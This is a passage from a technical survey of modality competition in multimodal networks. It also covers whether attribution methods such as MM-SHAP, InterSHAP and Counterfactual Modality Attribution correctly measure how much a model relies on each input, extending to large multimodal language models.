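φᵃ = g(a) + ½ [h(0) − g(0)]

φᵛ = h(v) − ½ [h(0) − g(0)]

The bracket is the same for every clip and depends on how the two branches respond to blank input, which may never have appeared in their training. Suppose a model distinguishes two emotions, with a positive score meaning joy and a negative score meaning anger. The sound branch gives +2 for joyful clips and −2 for angry ones, and the video branch gives +1 and −1. On blank input, the sound branch gives −5 and the video branch gives +5. The joint model is always right. But the sound part is 7 for joyful clips and 3 for angry ones, which always means joy, and the video part is −4 and −6, which always means anger. If the emotions are equally common, both in-model accuracies are 50%.

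Something similar may have happened with Gradient Blending, an older training method in the same comparison. Its joint model reached 62.03% accuracy on CREMA-D, but its in-model accuracies were only 19.58% for sound and 16.89% for video.

In early fusion, the distortion can go the other way. The term φ(a, v) depends on both the video and the sound, so the part credited to sound can include evidence from the video. That would explain why sound's in-model accuracy is 76.53% in the last row of the table, while a model with the same architecture trained on sound alone reached 61.29%.

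The 22.72% figure for video would therefore be weak evidence by itself, but a second measurement supports it. Li and colleagues took the joint model's features just before its final layer and fitted a linear predictor from them to the outputs of each separately trained model. They use the term "competition strength" for the share of variation that the predictor misses. For late fusion, this measurement needs no blank inputs. After ordinary training, the predictor missed 46% of the variation in the sound model's outputs and 76% in the video model's. After adjusted training, it missed 66% for sound and 51% for video. So the joint model's features initially retained less of what the video-only model learned than of what the sound-only model learned, and the adjustment reversed this.

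### Why one modality holds back another

The sound and video branches learn from a shared loss, a single measure of how wrong the combined prediction is. When the branches' scores are added and the loss is cross-entropy, the signal that reaches the video branch through the correct emotion's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the joint model gives that emotion. If the sound branch raises p from 0.5 to 0.98, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.02 and the video branch learns from a signal 25 times weaker, which is how modality competition arises.

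The shared loss depends on how well the network fits the training clips, so it can fall just as far if the network memorises training voices without learning to recognise emotion in new ones. In *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found this pattern on CREMA-D. Ordinary joint training reached a lower training loss than their balanced method but a higher test loss, and its training accuracy was much higher for sound than for video.

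Huang, Lin and colleagues (*Modality Competition*, 2022) proved that such competition occurs in a simplified setting with two modalities and a large number of classes, K. Each class has its own pattern in each modality. An input is the sum of a few patterns plus noise, and the correct class's pattern usually stands out. Sometimes that pattern is too weak to identify the class, which happens with small probability μ₁ in the first modality and μ₂ in the second. The joint network passes each modality through one layer of neurons, adds the results, and is trained by gradient descent from small random weights.

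A network trained on one modality fits its training data perfectly and has a test error of about μ₁ or μ₂. The joint network also fits its training data perfectly, but for each class it learns the pattern of only one modality well. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that this is the first or the second, the joint test error is about

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

The joint error is a weighted average of the two unimodal errors, so joint training can't do appreciably better than the best single modality. With errors of 1% and 4% and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the joint error is 1.9%. A network that had learned both patterns could in principle do far better, since it would err mainly when both were weak.

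Let Γ measure how well the best neuron for a class matches that class's pattern in one modality. Early in this network's training, Γ grows at each step by an amount proportional to Γ^(q−1), where q is at least 3 and depends on the shape of the neurons' response, so better matches grow faster. If q = 3 and the matches for two equally strong patterns start at 0.011 and 0.010, the second is still at about 0.1 when the first reaches 1. The ratio between them has grown from 1.1 to about 10. The loss then starts to fall, and the second match never catches up.

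Which modality the network learns depends on the strength of each pattern and on the random starting weights. Huang and colleagues prove that even a much weaker modality has some chance of being the one learned. Two joint models trained on the same data could therefore depend on different modalities for the same class.

The theorem guarantees less about the neglected modality than the paper's discussion suggests. It shows that the neglected encoder, used alone, has a test error of at least 1/K, which Huang and colleagues describe as almost random guessing. But random guessing among K classes has an error of 1 − 1/K, and an encoder could have an error of 1/K by failing on just one class. Their experiment on classifying items from images and text provides more direct evidence. After joint training, they froze the image encoder and used it to classify items without text. Accuracy dropped to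 zero for some classes, such as "fabric", that an ordinary image-only model could partly recognise.

### The modality learned first need not help most

Zhang, Latham and Saxe studied deep linear networks, which stack several layers without any nonlinear step between them. Here the statistics of the data determine which modality the network learns first. Fernando and colleagues restate the condition under which a network starts with the less useful one:

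‖C_y1‖ > ‖C_y2‖ and C_y1 C₁⁻¹ C_y1ᵀ < C_y2 C₂⁻¹ C_y2ᵀ

C_y1 is the covariance between the target and the first modality, and C₁ is the covariance of that modality with itself. The first inequality means that the network learns the first modality sooner, and the second means that the first modality alone explains less of the target. This combination is called superficial modality preference.

The two inequalities can both hold because covariance depends on scale. Let the target be y = 0.1x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with standard deviations of 5 and 0.5. Their covariances with y are 2.5 and 0.5, so a network with small starting weights learns x₁ about five times as fast. Yet x₁ explains only 20% of the variance of y, while x₂ explains 80%. If we rescale both inputs to the same variance, x₂ has twice the covariance with y that x₁ has, and the network learns x₂ first.

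A linear network may still learn the second modality if it trains for long enough. But Zhang, Latham and Saxe found that the network relies on only one modality for longer when fusion happens in a deeper layer. In networks with more parameters than the data can determine, the bias toward the first modality can become permanent.

*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that events early in training have lasting effects on how a network combines its sources. This happens even with stereo images, where neither source is more informative, so the problem doesn't require a difference in usefulness. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes the loss of a modality partly to the fusion layers, where single neurons mix features from several modalities. Networks also tend to learn simple representations with few independent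 directions. These causes can operate alongside a weakening gradient, and the CREMA-D accuracies alone can't separate them.

### Does the less accurate modality usually prevail?

Other datasets show different patterns from CREMA-D. AV-MNIST, which pairs images and recordings of digits, is a natural comparison because Li and colleagues used the same kind of encoder for it. Unimodal accuracy was 65.14% for images and 39.61% for sound. Images also had higher in-model accuracy in the late-fusion model, at 55.83% compared with 16.05% for sound.

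Sound still lost 24 points, while images lost only 9. During the first nine passes through the training data, the model's accuracy from images was close to its full accuracy, while its accuracy from sound was near chance and improved only later. Competition here widened the better modality's lead. A relevance score that followed the trained model would rank the modalities in the same order as unimodal accuracy but overstate the difference between them.

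An appendix reports the same reversal on Kinetics-Sound, a collection of videos of human actions, as on CREMA-D. Video was more accurate than sound alone, 49.23% against 42.06%, but less accurate inside the late-fusion model, 23.84% against 39.92%. This time the joint model reached 52.78%, more than either unimodal model, so a user who looked only at joint accuracy would see nothing wrong.

Li and colleagues conclude that their results don't support a correlation between how informative a modality is and how much competition it faces. Besides CREMA-D, they cite UR-FUNNY, where video had both the lowest unimodal accuracy (53.16%) and the lowest competition strength. I put less weight on UR-FUNNY because a video-only model so close to chance may produce outputs that are easy to imitate.

 

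Six datasets are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but they show that training does not always favour the modality with the highest unimodal accuracy.

### What newer experiments find

Fernando and colleagues reran the CREMA-D comparison and reported a spread for each result. Ordinary joint training reached 60.26% accuracy. Within the joint model, accuracy was 58.02% for sound and 22.69% for video, almost exactly the earlier figures. Models trained on a single modality were much closer to each other than before, at 59.31% for sound and 61.04% for video. The rerun therefore reproduced video's sharp drop in accuracy inside the joint model, but not the large lead video had over sound when each was trained separately.

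Fernando and colleagues' rerun on UR-FUNNY contradicts the earlier result. Text did no better than guessing inside Li and colleagues' late-fusion model, but in the rerun its in-model accuracy was 62.49%, close to the text-only model's 63.74%. The three modalities also ranked in the same order by in-model accuracy as by unimodal accuracy. Training on this dataset evidently doesn't always make a model neglect its best modality.

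Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, varied the imbalance between modalities directly. They divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into two parts and treated each part as a modality. Every example paired two different photographs of the same class, one from each part. The part with fewer photographs was the weaker modality, because a network trained on it had less to learn from. To get in-model accuracy, they passed each encoder's features through its own half of the joint model's final layer, which avoids blank inputs. The results in per cent were:

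| Share of photographs, weaker and stronger | Unimodal, weaker | Unimodal, stronger | In-model, weaker | In-model, stronger | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 95 | 22.9 | 76.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 | 34.0 |
| 10 and 90 | 36.8 | 75.8 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 51.5 |
| 20 and 80 | 51.8 | 74.5 | 50.8 | 55.9 | 68.1 |
| 30 and 70 | 59.9 | 73.0 | 57.0 | 63.3 | 78.6 |
| 50 and 50 | 68.6 | 68.1 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 82.5 |

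In the most unequal split, the stronger modality's accuracy fell from 76.3% alone to 18.9% in the joint model. With a 10/90 split, the weaker modality was slightly more accurate than the stronger one in the joint model. The same design on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, gave a clearer reversal when the weaker modality had 1% of the photographs. The weaker modality's accuracy rose from 6.5% alone to 9.0% in the joint model, while the stronger modality's fell from 74.5% to 4.9%.

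Repetition probably explains much of this. In the split of 5 and 95, each photograph in the smaller part appears with about 19 different partners. The network can quickly memorise the small part and use it to fit every training label, so learning from the large part would improve the fit very little. Real modalities rarely differ in this way, so the size of the effect may differ for them. But in the table, the gap between unimodal and in-model accuracy shrinks steadily as the modalities become more equal, and some of it remains even in the equal split.

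Burenko and Vetrov also report a real dataset with no such gap, Hateful Memes, in which a model must classify an image together with its caption. Text reached 71.3% alone and 72.2% inside the joint model, while images reached 51.4% alone and 53.8% inside the joint model.

### Training methods that rebalance modalities

Li and colleagues' method computes the split between modalities during training and compares how much probability each part gives the right label. If s is the average log-probability, the relative strength of sound is r = exp(sᵃ − sᵛ). The method multiplies the gradient for sound by

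κ = exp(−α (r − τ))

where α sets the strength of the adjustment and τ is a reference based on the running average of earlier differences. With α = 1, sᵃ = −0.5, sᵛ = −1.5 and τ = 2, r is 2.72 and the gradient for sound shrinks to 49% of its size. The corresponding factor for video is 1.14. Because the reference is a running average, the method allows one modality to stay ahead and mainly resists a growing lead.

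Fernando and colleagues' method, MIMO, gives each encoder an extra output layer with its own loss, and adds a penalty for whichever modality is furthest from the best loss it could reach alone. The video loss stays high until the video encoder has learned something, so the encoder keeps getting a learning signal however well the sound fits the labels. On CREMA-D, MIMO raised joint accuracy from 60.26% to 75.96% and video's in-model accuracy from 22.69% to 59.76%.

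The general benefit of such methods is less certain. When Fernando and colleagues reran Li and colleagues' method on CREMA-D, it reached 46.63% accuracy, compared with 78.48% in the original paper. Burenko and Vetrov report that several published results on this dataset are inflated by data leakage, in which information about the test clips reaches the model during training. On their clean split, ordinary late fusion reached 56.7% and the best of six rebalancing methods reached 65.0%. Averaging the outputs of separately trained sound and video models gave 71.1%.

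### When a low score for the better modality is correct

The two late-fusion models for CREMA-D in Li and colleagues' experiment have the same unimodal accuracies, but the first gets its correct answers mostly from sound, and the second gets more of them from video. A faithful relevance method would most likely rank sound first for the first model and video first for the second. Because video has the higher unimodal accuracy, a check against unimodal accuracy would seem to show that the method fails on the first model, when it had in fact detected a fault in training. A method that ranked video first for both models would pass the same check without revealing the fault.

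Joint accuracy can help to interpret a low relevance score for the more accurate modality. If the joint model does clearly worse than the best unimodal model, it is failing to use available information, and the low score plausibly reflects that failure. If the joint model does better than every unimodal model, the low score might instead reflect harmless redundancy. Neglect is still possible in that case, since adjusted training raised joint accuracy on Kinetics-Sound from 52.78% to 56.93%.

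Another check is to compare the joint model with an average of separately trained unimodal models. In the equal split of CIFAR-100, the joint model reached 82.5%, well above the unimodal accuracies of about 68%, but an average of two separate networks reached 86.9%, so joint training had left some useful information unused. On Hateful Memes the joint model did better than the averaged models, which is harder to interpret. It may have learned from the combination of image and text, or, as Burenko and Vetrov suggest, the image encoder may merely have helped the text encoder train for longer before it overfitted.

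## Can a relevance method be wrong about the model it explains?

Relevance methods often don't describe the joint model faithfully, although the CREMA-D comparison was based on the assumption that they do. Different methods produce different results for the same model, and in an experiment where the right answer was known, several popular methods ranked the wrong modality first.

### Three measurements of LXMERT

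Researchers have used three methods to measure how much LXMERT, which answers questions about images, uses text. Parcalabescu and Frank applied MM-SHAP, which assigned 51.5% of the credit to text. They also deleted one modality at a time and found that accuracy was 31% without the image and 8% without the question. For their Perceptual Score, Gat and colleagues measured how much accuracy the model lost when they swapped in content from other examples.

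| Measure | Image | Text | Text's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP (% of credit) | 48.5 | 51.5 | 52% |
| Accuracy lost after a swap (points) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 56% |
| Accuracy lost after deletion (points) | 41.5 | 64.5 | 61% |

The last row assumes that LXMERT started from the 72.5% accuracy that Parcalabescu and Frank report for this task. All three measures rank text first, but its lead ranges from slight to clear.

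Part of the range comes from what replaces the missing modality. When the question is removed, LXMERT has no hint of what kind of answer to give. A swapped question often provides one, probably because it asks for the same kind of answer as the original. In Gat and colleagues' results, the model answered 63.84% of yes/no questions correctly after the swap, but only 3.47% of questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number. Calculated from their figures, yes/no questions account for about 24 of the 27 percentage points of accuracy that remain after a question swap.

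Parcalabescu and Frank call LXMERT balanced on this task. They argue that deletion results reflect the task more than the model, since a phrase like "How many" narrows down the answer. They also reject the finding that LXMERT relies more on text, citing an average text share of 41.9%. But that figure comes from a different task, judging whether captions match images, for which they used a different output layer and a task-specific version of the model. On question answering, their own score leans slightly towards text. Even within caption matching, text's share was 35.5% for correct captions from one photo collection and 62.8% for random captions. Whether LXMERT relies more on text or on images therefore depends on its input, and part of the dispute comes from comparing results on different tasks.

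### What a missing correlation shows

Parcalabescu and Frank object to accuracy-based scores partly because a model can use an image and still be wrong. For example, ALBEF, another model for images and text, lost the ability to match captions to images after further training on question answering. They tested it on VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each image with its real caption and with a version in which one phrase is false. ALBEF rejected every correct caption, so its accuracy on those captions was zero and removing a modality could not lower it. MM-SHAP still gave text an average share of 62.4%. MM-SHAP therefore avoids the problem of zero accuracy, but this doesn't show that its score is right.

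On VALSE, Parcalabescu and Frank also tested whether text's share on a case was correlated with whether the model got that case right. The rank correlations were around 0.02 for most models and kinds of alteration, and at most 0.12. In one comparison, LXMERT ranked the correct caption above the false one 69.2% of the time when the captions involved small numbers. It did so only 42.6% of the time when the false captions had small numbers and the correct ones had larger numbers, which suggests a bias towards small numbers. Text's share was nearly the same in both conditions, at 47.3% and 46.4%.

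They conclude that accuracy and MM-SHAP measure different things, which seems right. The near-zero correlations and stable scores are much weaker evidence that MM-SHAP measures reliance correctly. Random numbers would also be uncorrelated with accuracy, and a score that stayed near 50% for every model would be just as stable. The test also uses the joint model's accuracy on individual cases, so the correlations don't show whether the modality that predicts better alone gets the higher share.

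### A test with a known answer

To test whether a relevance method is wrong, researchers need a model whose reliance on each modality is known. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues trained such models on coloured handwritten digits, each paired with a short text record containing another number. They drew the two numbers independently, so neither gives any information about the other. One classifier learned to report the number in the image, and another the number in the text. Both received image and text together and used the same multimodal language model, Gemma 3, with a small network on top.

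The image classifier was right on 95.4% of test cases and the text classifier on all of them. Since the other input is useless for the label, each classifier must get its answers from the intended modality. Hasić and colleagues then ran each relevance method on 100 inputs per classifier, with three random seeds, and counted how often the intended modality came first:

| Method | Correct, image classifier (%) | Correct, text classifier (%) | Image's share, image classifier (%) | Image's share, text classifier (%) |
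|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 94.3 | 12.0 | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7 | 40.0 | 63.1 | 51.6 |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0 | 97.0 | 45.0 | 35.4 |
| EAGLE | 67.7 | 93.7 | 55.9 | 30.7 |
| MULTIVIZ | 57.3 | 100 | 51.7 | 26.5 |
| InterSHAP | 100 | 100 | 91.2 | 2.0 |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 100 | 100 | 87.7 | 4.8 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from altered inputs, and EAGLE searches for the parts of an input that are sufficient or necessary for an output. InterSHAP computes effects for whole modalities and their interaction. Hasić and colleagues propose a new method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA).

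A method that ignored the model and always ranked the image first would score 100% on the image classifier and 0% on the text classifier. Input×Gradient comes close to that pattern, and MM-SHAP tends toward the opposite one. Testing Input×Gradient only on the image classifier, or MM-SHAP only on the text classifier, would have made the method look nearly perfect.

In the last two columns, every method gave the image a larger share on the image classifier than on the text classifier, so all of them responded to the change of model. But the difference was only 6.6 points for Input×Gradient and 9.6 for MM-SHAP, and both methods leaned strongly towards one modality. Such scores might still help to compare two similar models, but a score of 50% doesn't show that the modalities count equally.

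Unimodal accuracy would very likely have identified the right modality for both classifiers and so exposed the wrong rankings. Hasić and colleagues don't report it, but the design makes it predictable. A model trained only on the irrelevant number could do no better than guess among ten digits, while one trained only on the relevant number should do about as well as the joint classifier. The comparison works here because, by design, the modalities aren't redundant, the task doesn't require combining them, and the irrelevant one contains nothing useful to learn.

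The experiment determines which modality should rank first but not its exact share, so InterSHAP's 91.2% is not necessarily better than CMA's 87.7%. Some of the low scores may also reflect how the methods were adapted. When a method scored only individual pieces of input, Hasić and colleagues combined those scores into modality scores. Parcalabescu and Frank had tried MM-SHAP only on encoder models, leaving models that generate text word by word, such as Gemma, for later work.

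### What the two successful methods share

InterSHAP and CMA treat each modality as a single player and keep the interaction separate. With an image and a text, each method runs the model on four inputs: both originals, only the original image, only the original text, and neither. If v is the output for each, then

image effect = v(image) − v(neither)

text effect = v(text) − v(neither)

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither)

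The three terms add up to the output with both originals minus the output with neither. *MSCR* defines a modality's own effect in InterSHAP as its Shapley value minus its interactions. With two modalities, this reduces to the formulas above, so the two methods differ mainly in what they substitute for an original.

CMA generates its replacements with diffusion models, which are trained to turn noise or masked text into plausible data. It uses them to search for a similar image and text that the classifier would put in another class. The image generator adds noise to the original image and removes it again, and the text generator replaces whole lines or sentences. The search favours candidates that lower the probability of the original class. It accepts a candidate only if the new class persists after several rounds of adding noise to the edited image and reconstructing it.

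The output is the log-odds of the original class. Suppose the log-odds are 4 for the original pair, 3 for the original image with the edited text, and −4 for the edited image with either text. The image effect is 7, the text effect is 0 and the interaction is 1, so their shares are 87.5%, 0% and 12.5%. The ordinary Shapley value would split the interaction equally, giving the image 7.5 and the text 0.5.

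This small difference can easily get lost when one paper adapts another's method. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) adapts InterSHAP to models that predict the survival of brain-tumour patients from tissue images and gene activity. Its printed formulas use each modality's full Shapley value as its main effect, so the text in the example would get 0.5 instead of 0, even though both papers call the method InterSHAP.

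### Likely causes of the wrong rankings

Hasić and colleagues don't trace each failure to a cause, but the way the methods are built suggests several. One is that MM-SHAP adds up absolute values, so its sampling errors don't cancel. Suppose the text has 40 tokens that have no effect, and sampling error gives each an estimated value of 0.02 or −0.02. Their absolute values add up to 0.80. If the image patches total 0.60, the text gets 57% of the total relevance despite having no effect. Parcalabescu and Frank report that taking more samples makes little difference to averages over a dataset, because the fluctuations average out. But averaging over more cases does not remove this error, since absolute values are never negative.

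Input×Gradient assigned the image more than three quarters of the relevance even when the classifier based its answer on the text. This could be because the image has more values than the text, or because its values are on a different scale.

Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, try to correct for such differences. Their method masks random parts of one input, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and applies a penalty that can drop a whole modality. They adjust the penalty for the number of pieces in each modality and for their variance, because it would otherwise favour modalities with many pieces or low variance. A modality's importance is the length of its coefficient vector. They list further normalisation of the modality shares as future work, so the adjustment does not settle how to compare modalities made of different pieces.

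A reference input can also change how the model behaves. SHAPE, the accuracy-based method that uses blanks, attributed 87.8% of the image classifier's performance to interaction and only 10.0% to the image, although the label depends on the image alone. This is probably because the classifier had never seen an example without text and failed when the text was blank. If SHAPE's shares follow the formulas above, the classifier's accuracy with the image and no text was only about 19%. The result would then fairly describe how the classifier behaves with blanks but be misleading about how it behaves with ordinary text. The glioma study guards against this by replacing missing data with average features and then repeating the analysis with shuffled data and with zeros.

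Changing the scale of the output can also create an interaction. The glioma study uses the logarithm of a patient's risk because exponentiating it would multiply effects that the model had added. Suppose the tissue image and the gene activity each add 1 to a log-risk of 0. The output is then 0 with neither input, 1 with either alone and 2 with both, so there is no interaction. After exponentiation, these outputs become 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the interaction accounts for 46% of the total change. Two methods could therefore disagree about a model just because one is applied to log-odds and the other to probabilities.

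Scores that leave out interactions can assign the same shares of relevance to very different models. Amit and colleagues tested their information-based score on artificial outputs computed from two independent random numbers. Each number got a share of about 50%, whether the output was their sum or their product.

Explanations made separately for each modality don't show how much each modality contributed to the prediction. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical note. In the example, the model relies on the phrase "common cold" and ignores the X-ray. But one explanation method highlights regions of the lungs and another highlights words, so a doctor may think the model used the X-ray. Each method shows which parts matter most within its own modality, so it highlights something even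 if the whole modality has almost no effect.

### Agreement between methods is not a check by itself

When several relevance methods disagree, trusting the ones that agree with each other can mislead. Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026) show why in *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*. They trained separate networks on three kinds of brain scan to predict children's scores on cognitive tests, then applied three gradient methods to each network. The resulting relevance scores rank features within one kind of scan and don't compare whole modalities, but the same caution applies to scores that do.

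For an input v, a reference v′ and feature j, the methods compute:

Saliency = ∂f(v)/∂vⱼ

Input×Gradient = vⱼ × ∂f(v)/∂vⱼ

Integrated Gradients = (vⱼ − v′ⱼ) × the average of ∂f/∂vⱼ on the straight path from v′ to v

Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient gave very similar results, with correlations of at least 0.9596 in the selected models. Saliency differed, and in one case its correlation with Integrated Gradients was −0.3463.

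The close agreement between the two methods is unsurprising given their formulas. Rahman and colleagues used zeros as the reference, so both methods multiply a gradient by the input value. In a linear model the gradient is constant, so the two methods give identical scores. For example, with weights of 10 and 1 and inputs of 0.1 and 5, both give the features scores of 1 and 5, while Saliency gives 10 and 1. The two methods would agree closely on any nearly linear model, whether or not multiplying by the input was a sensible way to measure importance.

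Rahman and colleagues warn that the agreement shows only that two related methods are consistent with each other. They do not take it as evidence that the explanations are faithful, that the highlighted brain regions matter biologically, or that the results would hold after retraining. They still average the three methods into one score, which gives two thirds of the weight to the two that are nearly the same.

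Agreement across different models is also of limited use for checking whether a score is faithful to one particular model, since a method that measured only the data would agree too. *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* compares its built-in scores with Shapley values from two other classifiers trained on the same data. In all three models, brain scans rank first on an Alzheimer's dataset, and behaviour and environment rank first on a dataset about adolescents, though the percentages differ. Because the models were trained separately, this agreement suggests that these modalities carry strong information about the diagnoses.

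Random sampling accounts for some of the disagreement, since two methods are unlikely to agree more closely than two runs of the same method. When Qin and colleagues ran each method repeatedly on the same LXMERT inputs, the average correlation between the runs' rankings of the pieces was only 0.69 for MM-SHAP, 0.60 for LEMON and 0.55 for DIME, another method based on masking.

Human judgement cannot easily settle which explanation is right either. Qin and colleagues show a picture of someone brushing their teeth, with a question about bad breath that LXMERT answers wrongly. LEMON highlights the mouth, MM-SHAP gives a diffuse pattern, and DIME's highlights shift towards the hair. They judge LEMON's explanation plausible. But a model that answers wrongly may have relied on the wrong part of the image, and in that case an explanation that looks strange would be the faithful one.

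Their numerical test avoids this by removing pieces of the input in order of claimed importance and measuring how far the output falls. On LXMERT, DIME scored 1.41, LEMON 1.37 and MM-SHAP 0.99, where higher is better. The test checks the ranking of single pieces, so it is not direct evidence about the shares of whole modalities. It also relies on deletion, which raises doubts about what should replace a missing piece.

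### Shortcuts, and the limits of the new method

A classifier may use its modalities normally in most cases and depend on an irrelevant mark in a few. Hasić and colleagues tested for this by planting shortcuts. In one set of digit images, a small marker in the corner indicated the digit 0 in 2% of examples. In another set, a line of text beginning "Site:" indicated the label in 2%. In 2,182 chest X-ray studies with reports, a hospital marker in the image indicated an abnormal result in 6%. They kept test cases in which the classifier followed the shortcut against the other evidence.

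On ordinary digit examples, CMA gave the image 39.6% of the credit, the text 41.2%, and the rest to interaction. The corner marker raised the image's share to 74.9%, and the "Site:" line raised the text's share to 72.9%. On the X-ray studies, CMA gave the text 71.7% of the credit without a shortcut, but gave the image 77.7% when the hospital marker was present.

Unimodal accuracy would be a poor way to find such cases. A marker in 2% of examples can raise an image-only model's accuracy by at most two percentage points, and other differences between models can easily hide a gain that small. A relevance score for each prediction can reveal the change because it isn't averaged over the other 98% of examples.

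Hasić and colleagues flag a case when its three effects are unlike those of a reference set of inputs. At one threshold, this caught all the image shortcuts and 73.8% of the text shortcuts with no false alarms. They also report how often a shortcut case would look more unusual than an ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the digits, this was 0.987 for CMA, 0.985 for InterSHAP and 0.438 for MM-SHAP. CMA's clearer advantage over InterSHAP is that its edits show where the shortcut is. The overlap between its edited regions and the corner marker scored 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.56 for the best of the other methods.

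The samples were small, with 15 candidates in each digit group and 10 in each X-ray group before filtering. Even if a method caught 10 out of 10, its true rate could plausibly be as low as about 70%.

CMA's results also depend on which edits its search finds. An accepted edit may change only one modality. If it leaves the text unchanged, the text effect and the interaction are zero by construction, even if a different text edit would have altered the prediction. The classifier guides both the proposal and the selection of text edits but only the selection of image edits, so the search treats the two modalities unequally. When no edit changes the class, which happened in 1.5% of X-ray cases, the method uses the candidate that lowered the original class's score most and flags the case. An edit that changes the prediction may also make no medical sense.

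One of the paper's tests could hardly have failed. Hasić and colleagues gradually removed one modality's content and saw its share fall towards zero. As they note, a completely blank modality is the same in all four inputs, so the formula has to give it no effect.

The screening for unusual cases can also miss a shortcut that the classifier uses often, because the shortcut will look typical, and it may flag a good prediction that looks odd. Each explanation takes 45 to 71 seconds on one graphics processor, so the method suits occasional audits better than routine use. Apart from a trial on medical cases with a commercial model, the evidence comes from classifiers that Hasić and colleagues trained to follow a known rule. A method that works on those could still be wrong about a model that combines its inputs in more complicated ways.

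## Does the comparison carry over to large multimodal language models?

The comparison carries over only in part, because nobody trains a separate copy of a large general model on each modality. A multimodal language model answers written questions about images, sound and text, so a version trained only on images could not process the question. Researchers instead remove an input when they test the finished model, or ask the same question in one modality at a time. In the most direct test so far, models tended to follow whichever input left them less uncertain. But which input a model follows also depends on its general bias towards one modality and on the form and order of the inputs. These factors can outweigh the difference in uncertainty.

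### What removing an input measures

Removing an input from a large model measures the model's accuracy without that input. That accuracy depends on what the model learned in training and on how it handles the missing input.

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias*, tested Qwen2.5-VL, a model for images and text, on exam-style questions from the MMMU-Pro benchmark with either the image or the text removed. Given both, the 32-billion-parameter version answered 57.8% of the four-option questions correctly. Replacing the image with plain white lowered accuracy to 40.2%, and black or random noise gave almost the same result. With the image but no text, accuracy was 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

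The paper presents these results as evidence that such models depend too much on language. But the image-only prompt told the model to answer "the question" from the images, and the question was part of the missing text, so even an unbiased model would fail. The 40.2% is also ambiguous, since a model can rule out some options from general knowledge without learning much from the question's wording.

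A model's prior knowledge can account for most of its score. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models on naming a film's genres from its plot summary, its poster or both, and also tested eight of them with only the title. With the title alone, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B got 93% of its full score, and Gemma 4 E2B, the lowest of the eight, got 60%. Posters usually show the title, so a high score from the poster may only mean that the model knows the film. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 76.8 with the poster, 70.2 with the plot summary and 77.8 with both, on a 100-point scale that penalises both missing and wrongly added genres. These scores are therefore weak evidence that posters carry more information about genre than plots do.

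*Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) avoids this problem by using only questions that a model cannot answer from what it learned in training. That leaves the second problem, that a missing input can be unusual for the model. These models have seen plenty of text without images, but a question about an image that isn't there is odd, and the model may not treat the image as missing. Javadov and colleagues cite work by Asadi and colleagues (2026) in which models gave detailed descriptions of images that nobody had supplied. The film prompts in which Javadov and colleagues ask only for the genres don't mention any input that the model doesn't receive.

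### Medical cases with long descriptions

Medical questions about images usually come with a written description of the patient, which may be enough for a diagnosis. In a 2023 version of their study, Buckley and colleagues found that models given only the text of skin, eye, mouth and radiology cases could often match the accuracy they reached with images, according to *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 version of the study is titled *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*.

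*Which Modality Decides?* looks for the same reliance with a relevance score. It applies Counterfactual Modality Attribution, which swaps the original inputs for generated alternatives, to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model, on 47 dermatology cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each case has an image, a description and five possible answers. The average shares in 2026 were:

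| Length of description | Cases | Image (%) | Text (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 16 | 41.8 | 29.8 | 28.4 |
| Medium | 16 | 24.8 | 36.9 | 38.3 |
| Long | 15 | 16.1 | 52.7 | 31.2 |

The paper takes the rise in text's share as a sign that the method correctly measures growing reliance on text. That is plausible, since longer descriptions usually contain more clues. However, the method replaces whole sentences in the text, so a longer description also offers more places where an edit could change the answer. The rank correlation between length and text's share is 0.36, which leaves most of the variation between cases unexplained. A more direct test would compare each share with the model's accuracy on the same cases from the text alone and from the image alone.

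Other medical studies have also measured accuracy without the image. *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* tests several models released in 2025 on 200 cases. Removing the image made no statistically significant difference to the accuracy of Claude 4 Opus or Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, with 200 cases and accuracy near 80%, the standard error of each accuracy figure is almost three points, so the study could miss a modest benefit from the image. *Differential Accuracy and Concordance of ChatGPT and DeepSeek for Image-Based Questions* also reports no statistically significant difference for two chatbots on medical exam questions.

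Even if removing the image really doesn't change accuracy, the model may still use the image, for instance when it and the text support the same diagnosis.

### Following the input that leaves less doubt

A conflict test avoids some of these difficulties because it keeps every input. It gives the model inputs that support different answers and records which input the model follows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, built such a test by pairing pictures of coloured shapes with sentences that give the shape a different colour. They made the pictures harder by shrinking or partly hiding the shape, and the sentences harder by making the model infer the colour, for example from a statement that a square is the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings.

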